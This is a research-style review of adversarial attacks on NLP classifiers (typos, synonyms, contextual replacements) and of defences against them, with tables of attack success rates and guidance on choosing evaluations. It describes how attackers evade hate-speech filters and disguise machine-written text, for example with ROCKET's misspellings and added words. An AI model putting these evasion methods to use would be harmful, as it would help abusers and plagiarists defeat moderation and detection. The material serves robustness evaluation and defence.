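In one experiment, a random share of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs was replaced with WordNet synonyms to imitate an attempt to disguise machine-generated text. Even replacing every eligible word lowered the detector's accuracy by less than about 6 percentage points on text from GPT-2 and 14 on text from a small Llama 3 model.

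An invented example shows why the damage is limited. Suppose 240 of a text's 300 tokens come from the favoured half, when chance would give about 150. If someone replaces 120 tokens with synonyms, about half of the new ones will also come from the favoured half. The count falls to about 0.8 × 180 + 0.5 × 120 = 204, still far above 150. A detector that relies on a few telltale words could do much worse.

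Chang and colleagues did not collect disguised texts, so their study doesn't show how often people use a thesaurus to disguise their writing. They chose synonym replacement because it is simple and easy to control, and they describe paraphrasing whole sentences as more realistic. They also choose replacements at random, and a person would probably reject many of them, such as "gumption" for "sense" in a text about logic.

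Still, the example shows why synonym replacements should also have the malicious-user label. Someone passing off machine-written work as their own needs it to read well, and misspellings would make it less convincing. Morris and colleagues give a similar example of a plagiarist who has to fool a plagiarism checker with a paper that is still grammatical. Chen and colleagues claim only that ordinary users are the main source of synonym replacements, which may well be true. But an evaluator who took the single label to mean that malicious users don't replace words would wrongly leave synonyms out of a security test.

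### Sentences someone might have written

Contextual attacks often produce sentences that a real person could have typed, because the masked language models that propose the replacements learn to fill gaps from text that people have written. "We watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic teleplay" is a little odd, but nothing in it looks machine-generated.

On this view, the attack supplies some of the many sentences that the classifier will receive but wasn't trained on. It doesn't matter whether anyone would turn the original sentence into the altered one. The cause of an error is also easier to see when two sentences differ by only one or two words than when they come from unrelated reviews.

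A plausible altered sentence may need a new label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, BERT-Attack changes "I love the way" to "I hate the way", which resembles real negative reviews. An evaluator who treats the altered text as something another person might have written therefore can't just copy the original label.

Sentences that someone "might have written" can differ widely in probability. Suppose an attacker replaces three words one after another, and each replacement is 20 times less likely than the word it replaces. If the language model's probabilities matched how people write, the altered sentence would be $20^3 = 8{,}000$ times rarer than the original. The attacker then keeps the versions that fool the classifier, which may be unusual even among the model's proposals. An error on such a sentence is real if the label is correct, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users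 will run into the problem.

Chen and colleagues don't identify any group of people who replace words in a finished sentence with others that fit the context. The closest real inputs may be errors from predictive keyboards, which suggest words from context and can lead a hurried writer to accept the wrong one. But these keyboards also use the letters already typed, so their errors probably look different from BERT's. Malicious users could also make contextual replacements, since software that disguises machine-written text could use a masked language model as easily as WordNet.

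Of the three kinds of attack, contextual attacks least clearly imitate something people do. Their output can look more like ordinary text than text with random typos does, but mostly because it resembles a text other than the original.

### Whether the changes have to go unnoticed

Many researchers would object to including obvious misspellings in a test. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that readers and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and syntax errors, so a practical attack has to keep the grammar correct and make changes that people don't notice. The survey accepts visible errors only in examples used to make a model more robust. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still says the changes must be hard for people to notice.

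The requirement that changes be imperceptible comes from work on images. Mozes and colleagues point out that any change to the words of a text is visible, so researchers have used "imperceptible" more loosely, to mean different things. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks like the original, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. A small typo can be visually imperceptible and a good synonym semantically imperceptible, but a reader may still find the text odd in either case.

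*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?*, a 2022 paper that shares six authors with Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper, questioned the requirement. It distinguishes four roles for adversarial text and argues that each needs its own way of testing. Chen and colleagues' framework covers one of these roles, evaluating a model's robustness. It aims to imitate real inputs, which include obvious misspellings such as "takke", so they drop the requirement.

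How an attacker alters text depends on who will read it. Morris and colleagues describe someone who distributes illegal PDFs and alters them to get past an automatic filter. The people who download the files know about the changes and don't mind them as long as the files are still readable, so the changes only have to fool the filter.

Similarly, someone who posts an abusive comment may want readers to recognise the insult, and an obvious misspelling doesn't prevent that. Ye and colleagues tell their crowd workers that people invent spellings to avoid filters, to attract attention or to make a joke. In the last two cases, the writer wants readers to notice the change.

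A plagiarist, by contrast, has to deceive the reader. Whether a sentence looks suspicious to that reader also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence might look normal in a young child's homework but suspicious in an academic paper.

Le and colleagues argue that an attacker who posts many altered messages needs them to look human-written, because human moderators or software may remove messages that look machine-made. This is a weaker requirement than making the alterations unnoticeable. A moderator will see that "dirrrty" is not the standard spelling, but has little reason to think a program produced it.

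## Whether robustness to one kind of attack carries over to another

Testing a classifier against typos, synonyms and contextual replacements takes three sets of experiments. One set would be enough if models that withstand one kind of attack usually withstood the others. Researchers have tested whether they do by running several attacks on the same model, and by training a model on one kind of attack and testing it on another.

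### Two recent studies with opposite results

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) trained ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT that can read long texts, to predict which of two long answers people had preferred. It was right about 65% of the time. Typos introduced by DeepWordBug changed its choice on 25% of the test items, while synonyms substituted by TextFooler changed it on 15.6%.

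The team then gave the altered texts to GPT-4o. In relative terms, its accuracy fell by about 11% with the typos and 3% with the synonyms. From a starting accuracy of 69.4%, that would leave 62.0% and 67.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the typos removed more than a third of GPT-4o's advantage over guessing.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, where random synonym replacements did more damage than any other change they tried, including random typos. They asked Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, to grade students' short answers to science questions using a reference answer and grading rules.

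Both results can hold because replacing a word can make a student's correct answer wrong. For example, "The mass stays the same when ice melts" is correct. WordNet lists "volume" as a synonym of "mass", in the sense of bulk, but "The volume stays the same when ice melts" is false, so a model is right to reject it. An answer with a typo, such as "The mas stays the same when ice melts", is still clearly correct.

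Deng and colleagues examined two answers that the model rejected after a synonym replacement, and reported that such replacements can change the meaning or break the grammar. Paraphrasing the answers did little or no harm, which suggests that the model handles new wording well as long as the meaning stays the same.

In the answer-judging task, typos are more likely to change the correct label. People may well prefer the answer with better spelling, and grammar is one of the nine criteria that Jahan and colleagues use to measure quality. Some of GPT-4o's changed choices may therefore have been reasonable.

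The attacks differed too. Deng and colleagues altered words at random, while DeepWordBug and TextFooler target the words that matter most to the victim model, and TextFooler rejects synonyms too far in meaning from the original word. GPT-4o was also tested on texts that the attacks had tailored to ModernBERT, so its drop in performance measures how well those texts transfer to another model. An attack aimed at GPT-4o itself could lower its performance further.

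### A better search can reverse the ranking

Even on one model and one task, the ranking depends on which attack represents each family. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a typo attack called Charmer and compared it with older attacks.

Charmer ranks positions in the text rather than whole words. A text with 51 characters has 103 positions: the 51 characters, the 50 gaps between them, and the two ends. The attacker puts a space in each position in turn and measures the effect on the victim model. At the positions with the largest effect, the attacker then tries every character in the alphabet, keeps the most damaging edit, and ranks all the positions again. The standard version tries 20 positions per round and the fast version tries only one. DeepWordBug ranks the words once and makes a random edit in each.

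These are the results on film-review sentences for BERT and for Llama 2-Chat 7B, a general-purpose model from 2023. "Edits" is the average number of character edits:

| Attack | Kind | BERT: success | BERT: edits | Llama 2: success | Llama 2: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | typo | 81.4% | 3.7 | 50.8% | 5.2 |
| Charmer (fast) | typo | 100% | 1.7 | 95.5% | 2.6 |
| TextFooler | synonym | 95.2% | 17.2 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
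| BAE | contextual | 66.4% | 10.1 | 60.1% | 10.6 |
| BERT-Attack | contextual | 69.6% | 12.2 | 57.9% | 12.1 |

An evaluator who ran only DeepWordBug and TextFooler would conclude that both models handle typos better than synonyms. One who ran Charmer instead of DeepWordBug would conclude the opposite. Charmer's success rate may include some invalid texts, because Charmer can edit short words, such as changing "not" to "now".

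In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, TextFooler beat DeepWordBug on all five tasks with BERT and RoBERTa but lost to it on ModernBERT. The ranking of these two attacks therefore also depends on the classifier.

### Why a defence against one kind misses the others

Many defences work by undoing a specific change. A spelling corrector turns misspellings back into words. A defender can also merge synonyms, by giving all the words in a group the same code before classification. An invented example shows what each does when an attacker alters "a warm and funny film":

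| Altered text | After spelling correction | After merging synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| a warm and fnny film | a warm and funny film | unchanged, because "fnny" is in no group |
| a warm and comical film | unchanged | same code as "funny" |
| a warm and short film | unchanged | different code from "funny" |

Using both defences covers the first two rows if spelling correction comes first. The corrector turns "comcal" into "comical", which then gets the same code as "funny". In the other order, the merging step would not recognise "comcal". Neither defence helps with "short", which is correctly spelled and isn't a synonym of "funny".

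A spelling corrector can affect synonym attacks by accident. If the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues replaces unknown words with "a", it might remove a rare synonym such as "gargantuan". This would stop the word from misleading the classifier but would also remove the reviewer's opinion.

Robustness may not even carry over from one set of typos to another. The designers of the word recogniser and of Robust Encodings assumed attackers who follow strict rules about which letters they may edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer against both defences under five such rules, then dropped one rule at a time. These are the attack success rates on film-review sentences:

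| Rules for the attacker | Word recogniser | Robust Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| May also edit words under four letters | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| May also edit the same word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| May also edit last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| May also edit first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| May also use characters other than lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| No rules | 100% | 100% |

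Robust Encodings gives almost complete protection until the attacker can type a digit or a punctuation mark, and then it gives almost none. Letting the attacker change short words made no difference while the other restrictions on the attacker stayed in place, so edits such as "not" to "now" can't explain the drop. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked texts, is a more promising defence against typos.

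### Training on one kind of attack and testing on another

They tried this with BERT in 2024. One group of models trained on texts that Charmer had altered by a single character. Another trained on texts from TextGrad, an attack that uses gradients to choose word replacements. The team trained each kind of model five times on film-review sentences, then tested it with one-character typos and with TextFooler. In the table, the last two columns multiply clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed:

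| Training | Clean accuracy | Typo success | TextFooler success | Accuracy under typos | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% | 33% | 4% |
| On typos | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% | 69% | 4% |
| On word replacements | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% | 26% | 23% |

Training on one kind of attack helped against that kind but not the other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that training on word replacements made the model more vulnerable to typos. The typo attacks' success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.3%, but this is weak evidence because the reported spread between the five runs was 4.9 points. Success rates also count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, and this model misclassified more texts to begin with. Its accuracy under typos fell by about seven points, mostly because its clean accuracy had fallen.

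The test was also uneven because the typo attack could change one character, while TextFooler could replace many words. A model trained on typos might resist a single synonym slightly better than an ordinary model and still fail when TextFooler replaces five words. The 95.2% in both rows therefore rules out only a large benefit.

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, found some transfer with a different defence. Instead of retraining the classifier, they trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to rewrite every input before classification. The training data paired each text that TextFooler had altered, including the half-finished versions, with the original. It also included unaltered texts, which the rewriter had to leave alone. The rewriter saw no typos from an attack during training, yet it lowered DeepWordBug's success rate:

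| Attack | Kind | Film reviews: BERT alone | Film reviews: with rewriter | News: BERT alone | News: with rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | synonym | 95.2% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 27.0% |
| PWWS | synonym | 86.6% | 77.1% | 56.8% | 36.1% |
| DeepWordBug | typo | 81.4% | 74.7% | 61.1% | 50.3% |
| BAE | contextual | 66.1% | 65.8% | 15.2% | 12.7% |

On average over four datasets, the rewriter lowered attack success rates by about 25 percentage points for TextFooler, 12 for PWWS, 8 for DeepWordBug and 1 for BAE. The protection therefore carried over to PWWS, another synonym attack, and partly to DeepWordBug's typos, but hardly at all to BAE's contextual replacements.

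Gupta and colleagues think BAE resists the rewriter because its replacements come from a language model. That seems plausible, because a rewriter can only repair what looks wrong. T5 learned ordinary English before this training, so it can probably recognise "fnny" as a damaged word, and the rare words that TextFooler often uses may also stand out. But nothing looks wrong in "The film was terrible", even if the original word was "wonderful". If BAE has reversed the opinion, leaving the sentence unchanged is also correct.

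Retraining the classifier worked much worse in the same tests. On film reviews, ordinary adversarial training barely improved a BERT model's robustness to TextFooler and raised DeepWordBug's success rate from 81.4% to 89.9%. In this comparison and in the one by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, retraining on attacked text did not reliably protect against typos.

Robustness transfers more often between attacks that replace whole words. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) introduced an attack that combines HowNet with particle swarm optimisation. In its test on an LSTM, adding 692 of this attack's texts to the training data improved robustness to two competing attacks more than adding those attacks' own texts did. Choosing 692 valid texts by hand helped even more, so the quality of the training examples can matter more than whether they come from the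 attack used in the test. Hauser and colleagues also found that training on data similar to word-replacement attacks stops many of those attacks from succeeding.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Bangla sentiment classifiers after three kinds of adversarial training, and their table shows the remaining success rates:

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all kinds of attack |
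|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on everything gave the best result against each attack, but the differences are small and come from a single training run per model. Training on paraphrases protected slightly less well against paraphrases than training on back-translations did (a back-translation is a text that software has translated into another language and back). Ahmed and colleagues say that training on one attack also makes other attacks less successful, but they had not yet tested the models without adversarial training, so the table can't confirm this. BAE still succeeded more than half the time against models trained on a mixture of attacks.

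### Making a classifier less certain

Some defences don't target any particular change. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, trained BERT to be less confident in its answers. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With $K$ labels, label smoothing changes each target $y$ to

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

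With $\alpha$ set to 0.45 and two labels, the targets become 0.775 and 0.225. On Yelp reviews, this lowered TextFooler's success rate from 99.3% to 92.9% and BAE's from 55.4% to 45.1%. The success rate of a SemAttack version that replaces words and uses gradients fell from 93.6% to 36.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

The fall in SemAttack's success rate probably overstates the gain in robustness, because TextFooler still found misclassified versions of 92.9% of the reviews. Smoothing may have made the gradients less useful to SemAttack's search, although the two attacks also draw on different replacements. On natural language inference, the success rates of TextFooler and BAE fell by less than half a percentage point. Yang and colleagues did not test typos.

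### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

The name of an attack says little about how strong a test is. Four papers ran some of the same attacks on BERT classifiers of AG's News:

| Attack | Hauser, 2021 | Yang, 2022 | Gupta, 2023 | Abad Rocamora, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 88.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| DeepWordBug | – | – | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 74.8% | 15.2% | 17.1% |
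| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | – | – | 29.9% |

The results for TextFooler and DeepWordBug agree fairly well across papers, but BAE's success rate ranges from 14% to 75%, and BERT-Attack's from 30% to 79%. Different settings are the likely cause. BAE appears much weaker than DeepWordBug or stronger than it, depending on which paper's figure is used.

A limit on queries can also change the order. Gupta and colleagues set no limit and note that these tests have no established protocol. On film reviews, DeepWordBug averaged 35 queries per text, TextFooler 95 and PWWS 143. A limit of 50 would probably have stopped many of the synonym attacks early and had little effect on the typo attacks.

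Matching the amount of change is harder, because the families change text in different units. "Fnny" is one character edit away from "funny", and "comical" is seven. A cap of six edits would let an attacker misspell six words but would rule out this synonym. A cap on changed words would count the typo and the synonym equally, but a misspelled word keeps its meaning much more often than a replaced one.

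An evaluator could instead adjust each attack until people accept the same share of its texts as valid. The ratings by Chen and colleagues suggest that changing fewer words would not be enough to make the synonym attack's texts as acceptable as those with light typos, so that attack would also need stricter filters.

Discarding invalid texts after the attack is a poor substitute for checking validity during it, because most attacks stop at the first version that fools the model. If that version is invalid, the evaluator doesn't learn whether continuing the attack would have produced a valid one.

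To compare defences, the evaluator also has to run new attacks on each defended model. Texts that fooled the original model may fail against the defended one simply because the attacker chose them for a different model. The evaluator should repeat each kind of training several times and report clean accuracy alongside the attack success rates, since training on typos lowered clean accuracy by seven points.

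A small experiment could meet most of these conditions. The evaluator trains one classifier in four ways: normally, on typos, on synonyms and on contextual replacements. Each attack may change one word per text and has 20 candidates for each word. A nine-word sentence then has 180 altered versions per attack, few enough to test them all, so differences in search method and query limits don't affect the results. People check the candidates before anyone runs the classifier, so the model's errors can't influence which texts they see. The results fill a table of 12 cells, one for each combination of training method and attack, and the remaining differences between attacks come from their candidate words.

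## How to choose attacks for an evaluation

An evaluator could run every attack on a classifier and report every score, but would still have to decide which scores matter. A reasonable rule is to rely on the attacks whose output resembles the text that the classifier will receive. The argument for this rule has four premises:

1. A robustness score describes only the kind of altered text that the evaluator tested.
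2. Each kind of attack resembles some inputs that people send.
3. A classifier that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another.
4. The altered texts keep their correct labels.

If all four are true, the evaluator should find out what altered text to expect and choose the attack that resembles it.

### Where the argument is weak

It is hard to deny that a score describes only the kind of text tested, and the same is true of a certificate.

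The claim that attacks resemble real inputs is well supported for typos if the evaluator limits their number and kind. It is weaker for synonyms, because people vary their wording but seldom use the words an attack substitutes. It is weakest for contextual attacks, because it is unclear who would replace words in a finished sentence with others that merely fit the context.

Some researchers would put synonym attacks ahead of typo attacks. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) call the synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS realistic and the typo attack DeepWordBug unrealistic. They require a realistic altered text to keep its meaning and grammar, stay close to the original and avoid suspicion. They checked the altered texts with LanguageTool, a proofreading service. It filtered out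 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts and 7.31% of TextFooler's.

This shows that software can easily catch such typos, but real customers still write "trasnfer". TextFooler doesn't reliably meet the standard either, since human raters rejected most of its replacements. The ease of catching typos matters, though, for any system that corrects spelling before it classifies a text. The evaluator should attack the whole system, including the corrector, because many simple typos will be fixed before they reach the classifier.

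The choice of attack matters because robustness to one kind of attack does not fully carry over to the others. It carries over best between attacks that replace whole words, as synonym and contextual attacks do. A synonym attack is therefore probably a better substitute for a contextual attack than either is for a typo attack.

All three kinds of attack can change a text so much that its original label is no longer correct. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had people check the output of three published attacks. Only 31.5% of the texts from the typo attack, 25.5% from the contextual attack and 20.0% from the synonym attack were valid. Evaluators can mostly solve this problem for typo attacks by allowing fewer edits, but limiting the number of changed words helps much less with synonym and contextual attacks.

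The argument therefore works well for light typos, but synonym tests need strict filters and human checks. It is doubtful that contextual attacks imitate real inputs or reliably produce valid texts. They are more useful for finding possible errors that people can inspect than for producing a headline score.

### Should an evaluator pool every attack?

A security engineer might object that attackers use whatever works, including attacks the evaluator didn't expect, and so the evaluator should run every available attack and count a text as safe only if the classifier withstands them all. Choosing attacks in advance also lets a defender prepare for those attacks and neglect the rest. For example, Robust Encodings gave almost no protection once the attacker could type digits and punctuation.

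A pooled score, which counts a message as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack on it, makes sense where people try to evade the classifier. But it doesn't show how much trouble accidental errors will cause. Suppose a classifier handles 99% of messages with ordinary typos correctly, but a patient attacker could find a misclassified version of 90% of messages. The pooled score is then at most 10%. If nobody has a reason to attack the classifier, that score could lead a company to reject a good model.

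In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar separation in research on defences. They doubt that real attackers use synonym attacks much, but still consider well-made synonym replacements useful for testing how a model performs on varied input.

Even a security test shouldn't pool the results of every attack, because someone who posts abuse gains nothing from an altered comment that is no longer abusive. Suppose a typo attack gets 10 of 100 abusive comments past a filter, and a contextual attack gets 40 others past it, but 30 of those 40 are no longer abusive. The pooled result is 50 failures, but in only 20 of them did the filter miss a comment that was still abusive.

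The evaluator should test ordinary errors separately from attacks, and pool only the attacks that would serve an attacker's purpose. That pool may need methods beyond typos, synonyms and contextual replacements, such as look-alike characters and added text.

### Attacks chosen by convention

Many researchers choose attacks because earlier papers used them. For example, in July 2025, Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested a new defence in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, using TextAttack's default settings. They justify the choice by saying that TextAttack has limited support for newer attacks and that these three are widely recognised, and they cite 13 earlier papers.

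TextFooler and PWWS are synonym attacks, and TextBugger mixes synonyms with typos. Results from these three attacks therefore don't cover contextual attacks or measure robustness to typos alone.

The defence removes the most dominant direction from the vectors of each text's tokens. On film-review sentences, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9%. Wang and colleagues summarise each defence by its relative loss of accuracy, averaged over the three attacks. On a test that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the average loss was about 79% both for their defence and for DNE, an older defence against synonym attacks. The accuracies behind these averages are quite different:

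| Defence | Clean text | TextFooler | PWWS | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 73.0% | 22.0% | 19.2% | 4.7% |
| Wang and colleagues' defence | 82.2% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 16.3% |

DNE is slightly better against the two synonym attacks and much worse against TextBugger, probably because of the misspellings. The average doesn't show this difference, which a company that expects misspelled text would need to know about.

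Familiar attacks make it easier to compare a new defence with older ones if the settings match. An evaluator can keep one familiar attack as a reference and add others that suit the classifier's inputs.

Convention also influenced the choice of attacks for RobTest, the toolkit that Chen and colleagues released in 2023. They looked for attacks that simulate common inputs, test different abilities and have a long history of study. Attacks with a long history are better understood, but they aren't more likely to resemble what users write.

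### Steps for choosing an attack

An evaluator can turn the argument into seven decisions and should settle them before seeing any scores:

1. Identify who writes the inputs. Ordinary users and people trying to evade the classifier need separate tests.
2. Establish what each group wants. People who want a wrong answer usually want a particular one, so the test should count errors in that direction.
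3. Find out what they can see (nothing, a label or a confidence score) and how many attempts they can make.
4. Estimate how much they change. For accidental typos, count the misspelled words in a few hundred real messages. For deliberate evasion, the limit is usually the point at which the intended readers stop understanding the text.
5. Choose the kind of attack that produces these changes. If no attack does, collect real examples instead.
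6. Choose the score. An average score suits people who write one message without trying to cause an error. A worst-case score suits someone who can try many versions, and the number of versions tested should match the number they could try.
7. Ask people to label a sample of the altered texts without seeing the classifier's answers. For a worst-case score, sample the successful attacks. For an average score, sample all the versions.

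*A mixed-method approach to analyze the robustness of natural language processing classifiers*, a thesis from Ontario Tech University, is a precedent for combining such steps. It pairs attacks with a threat-modelling system in which users set the constraints, then uses human judgments of how manipulated the texts seem. Tighter constraints improve the texts but lower the attacks' success rate, so the thesis includes equations for balancing the two.

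A sample of 100 successful attacks is enough to roughly correct the success rate. If an attack succeeds on 40% of texts and people judge 75 of the 100 sampled successes valid, the attack fools the classifier with valid changes on about 30% of texts. Allowing for sampling error, the figure is probably between 27% and 33%. The true share of vulnerable texts could be higher, because an attack that stopped at an invalid version might have found a valid one if it had continued.

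The steps lead to different tests for these three classifiers:

| | Bank's message router | Hate-speech filter | Answer grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | customers | people who post abuse | students |
| What they want | the right department | to keep the post up | a fair grade, or an undeserved one |
| What they see | who replies | whether the post stays up | the grade |
| Likely changes | a typo or two | anything readers still understand | typos and different wording |
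| Attack | random keyboard typos | misspellings, look-alikes, added text | random typos, rewordings checked by teachers |
| Score | average | worst case within a query limit | average, for each type of error |

### A bank's message router

A bank uses a classifier to send each customer's message to the right department. Suppose 20% of the messages contain typos, and the classifier is right about 95% of clean messages and 85% of misspelled ones. Its expected accuracy is

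$$0.80 \times 95\% + 0.20 \times 85\% = 93\%.$$

Out of 10,000 messages, the bank's classifier would misroute 400 of the 8,000 clean ones and 300 of the 2,000 misspelled ones, for an overall accuracy of 93%. Perfect spelling correction would raise that only to 95%. A defence that raised accuracy on misspelled messages to 93% but lowered it to 92% on clean ones would reduce overall accuracy to 92.2%.

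The 85% should come from real customer messages that contain misspellings, labeled by bank staff. If there are too few of these, the evaluator can add keyboard typos to random words. Banking77 is a public collection of retail banking questions in 77 categories. Messages in the sample that Ganesh and colleagues used from it average 11.9 words, so one misspelled word is about 8% of a typical message.

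The bank has to run this test on every model it considers. Ganesh and colleagues found that accuracy on clean text was a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model would lose when typos were added. But they tested typos only on voice assistant requests, so their results may not hold for banking messages. Without training examples, none of their 41 models classified more than 80% of the Banking77 messages correctly, so a bank that wants 95% accuracy would probably have to train a classifier for the task.

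An evaluation also needs enough messages. With 500 messages and an accuracy of 93%, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points either way. On 500 voice assistant requests, the differences between Ganesh and colleagues' five best models were not statistically significant.

The bank would learn little from a worst-case score, because customers don't keep rewriting a message until the router fails. But if customers learned that the word "fraud" got a faster reply, some would start adding it. The bank would then need a separate test with added words, because typo attacks don't cover them.

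### A hate-speech filter

People who post abuse want to get past the filter and still be understood. To imitate them, Chen and colleagues (2022) drew on real examples, advice from experienced practitioners, earlier papers, competition reports and their own intuition. They chose six simple changes: insert a space, insert an irrelevant character, delete a character, swap two neighbouring characters, substitute a character, or add distracting words at the beginning or end.

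Their attack, ROCKET, adds the distracting words first. It then picks a few words at random, tries misspellings on them and moves on to other words until the label changes or none are left. These are the 2022 results against a BERT classifier of abusive tweets, where every attack could see only the predicted label. The last column shows how well the altered texts kept their abusive meaning, according to human raters:

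| Attack | Changes | Success rate | Queries | Meaning kept (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | synonyms | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | synonyms | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| Particle swarm | synonyms | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | contextual | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, lower setting | typos | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, higher setting | typos | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
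| ROCKET | typos and added words | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

ROCKET probably found more valid ways past the filter than DeepWordBug at its higher setting, which had the highest success rate, because ROCKET's texts nearly always kept their abusive meaning. One likely reason is that the words ROCKET adds can mislead the filter while leaving the insult intact. A test limited to typos, synonyms and contextual replacements would miss this weakness.

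The query limit should reflect how many attempts a user can make. If the platform suspends accounts after five removed posts, five attempts is a sensible limit for one account, but the limit should be higher for people who can easily open new accounts. ROCKET averaged 19 queries, so the 72.4% may be far too high for someone with only five attempts.

The test also has to use the kind of text the classifier will handle. On two collections of spam and legitimate emails, none of the attacks in the same study succeeded on more than 6.5% of messages, so results on abusive tweets would have been a poor guide to a spam filter's robustness. All these figures are for BERT, so the owner of a newer filter would have to repeat the test.

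Most people on the platform aren't trying to evade the filter, so a separate test should add ordinary typos to harmless posts and measure how many of those posts the filter wrongly removes.

### An answer grader

Students answering science questions make typos and express the same idea in different ways. If spelling isn't part of the assignment, a typo usually shouldn't change the grade. But "nitrate" and "nitrite" are different substances whose names differ by one letter, so a teacher has to decide whether a student who writes the wrong one has made a typing error or a scientific one. The evaluator should keep such cases out of the general typo score.

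The grader should also accept correct answers that use unfamiliar words, but synonym attacks are a risky way to test this because they can make a correct answer wrong, for example by replacing "mass" with "volume". Teachers could write alternative answers themselves, or check the replacements before anyone runs the grader.

Contextual replacements are useful here for testing whether the grader detects changes in meaning. Replacing "melts" with "freezes", for example, may turn a correct answer into an incorrect one that looks very similar. After a teacher relabels the altered answers, the evaluator can compare the grader's output with the new labels. A changed grade is often the correct result in this test.

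Some students may try to get marks for answers they know are wrong by listing every keyword they remember. Synonym and typo attacks don't imitate this, so the evaluator should collect or write such answers. The report should give the rate of wrong answers accepted separately from the rate of correct answers rejected, since a grader that accepted everything would get a perfect score on a test of only correct answers.

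An average over all answers can also hide unfairness. If 5% of students make most of the typos, a small overall loss could mean a large loss for those students. The evaluator should therefore report results by student as well as by answer.

### RobTest and its weighted score

*RobTest*, published by thunlp, a language research group at Tsinghua University, automates the parts of this process that don't require human judgment. According to its documentation, the user chooses the victim model, the data, the level of access, one of eight kinds of attack, the perturbation degree and the number of altered versions per text. The user also chooses an average score, a worst-case score or both and, for typos, whether to measure changes in characters or in words. Besides typos, synonyms and contextual replacements, the eight kinds of attack include look-alike characters, phonetic spellings, changed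 word endings, changed sentence structure and distracting text.

RobTest generates altered versions of each text at each perturbation degree, runs the victim model on them and calculates the scores. It then combines the scores with its weighted formula, $V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$, starting from the score for the heaviest changes. With $\beta = 0.5$, the calculation for RoBERTa-base and typos by malicious users, placed by fixed rules, goes as follows:

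| Characters changed | Worst-case score | Running total | Weight in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.6% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.1% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.28 | 6.3% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 1.19 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 13.5 | 7.34 | 25% |
| 5% | 35.5 | 21.42 | 50% |

The final score of 21.4 depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model. It would be 30.6 with $\beta = 0.2$ and 9.6 with $\beta = 0.8$.

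The choice of perturbation degrees matters just as much. According to its documentation, RobTest covers degrees from 10% to 60% by default, while the published results start at 5%. Without the 5% level, the calculation gives 7.3 rather than the published 21.4, so a user who compared a default result with the published one could wrongly conclude that their own model was much less robust.

Very different models can also get the same score. A model that scored 21.4 at every degree would tie with RoBERTa-base, although RoBERTa-base is much better on lightly altered text and much worse on heavily altered text. If real inputs have typos in about 5% of characters, the relevant score for RoBERTa-base is 35.5.

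RobTest uses the same weights for every attack. The human ratings that Chen and colleagues suggest as alternative weights overlap with their scores at four degrees: 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%. If $v_d$ is the share of successful attacks that people found valid at degree $d$, the weighted score is

$$\frac{\sum_d v_d\,\theta_d}{\sum_d v_d}.$$

For malicious users' typos, this gives 21.1, almost the same as before. For ordinary users' typos, limited to one edit per word, it gives 39.9 instead of the original formula's 53.0. People can still read most texts with light typos in half the words, so the original formula gives those texts too little weight if validity is the only concern.

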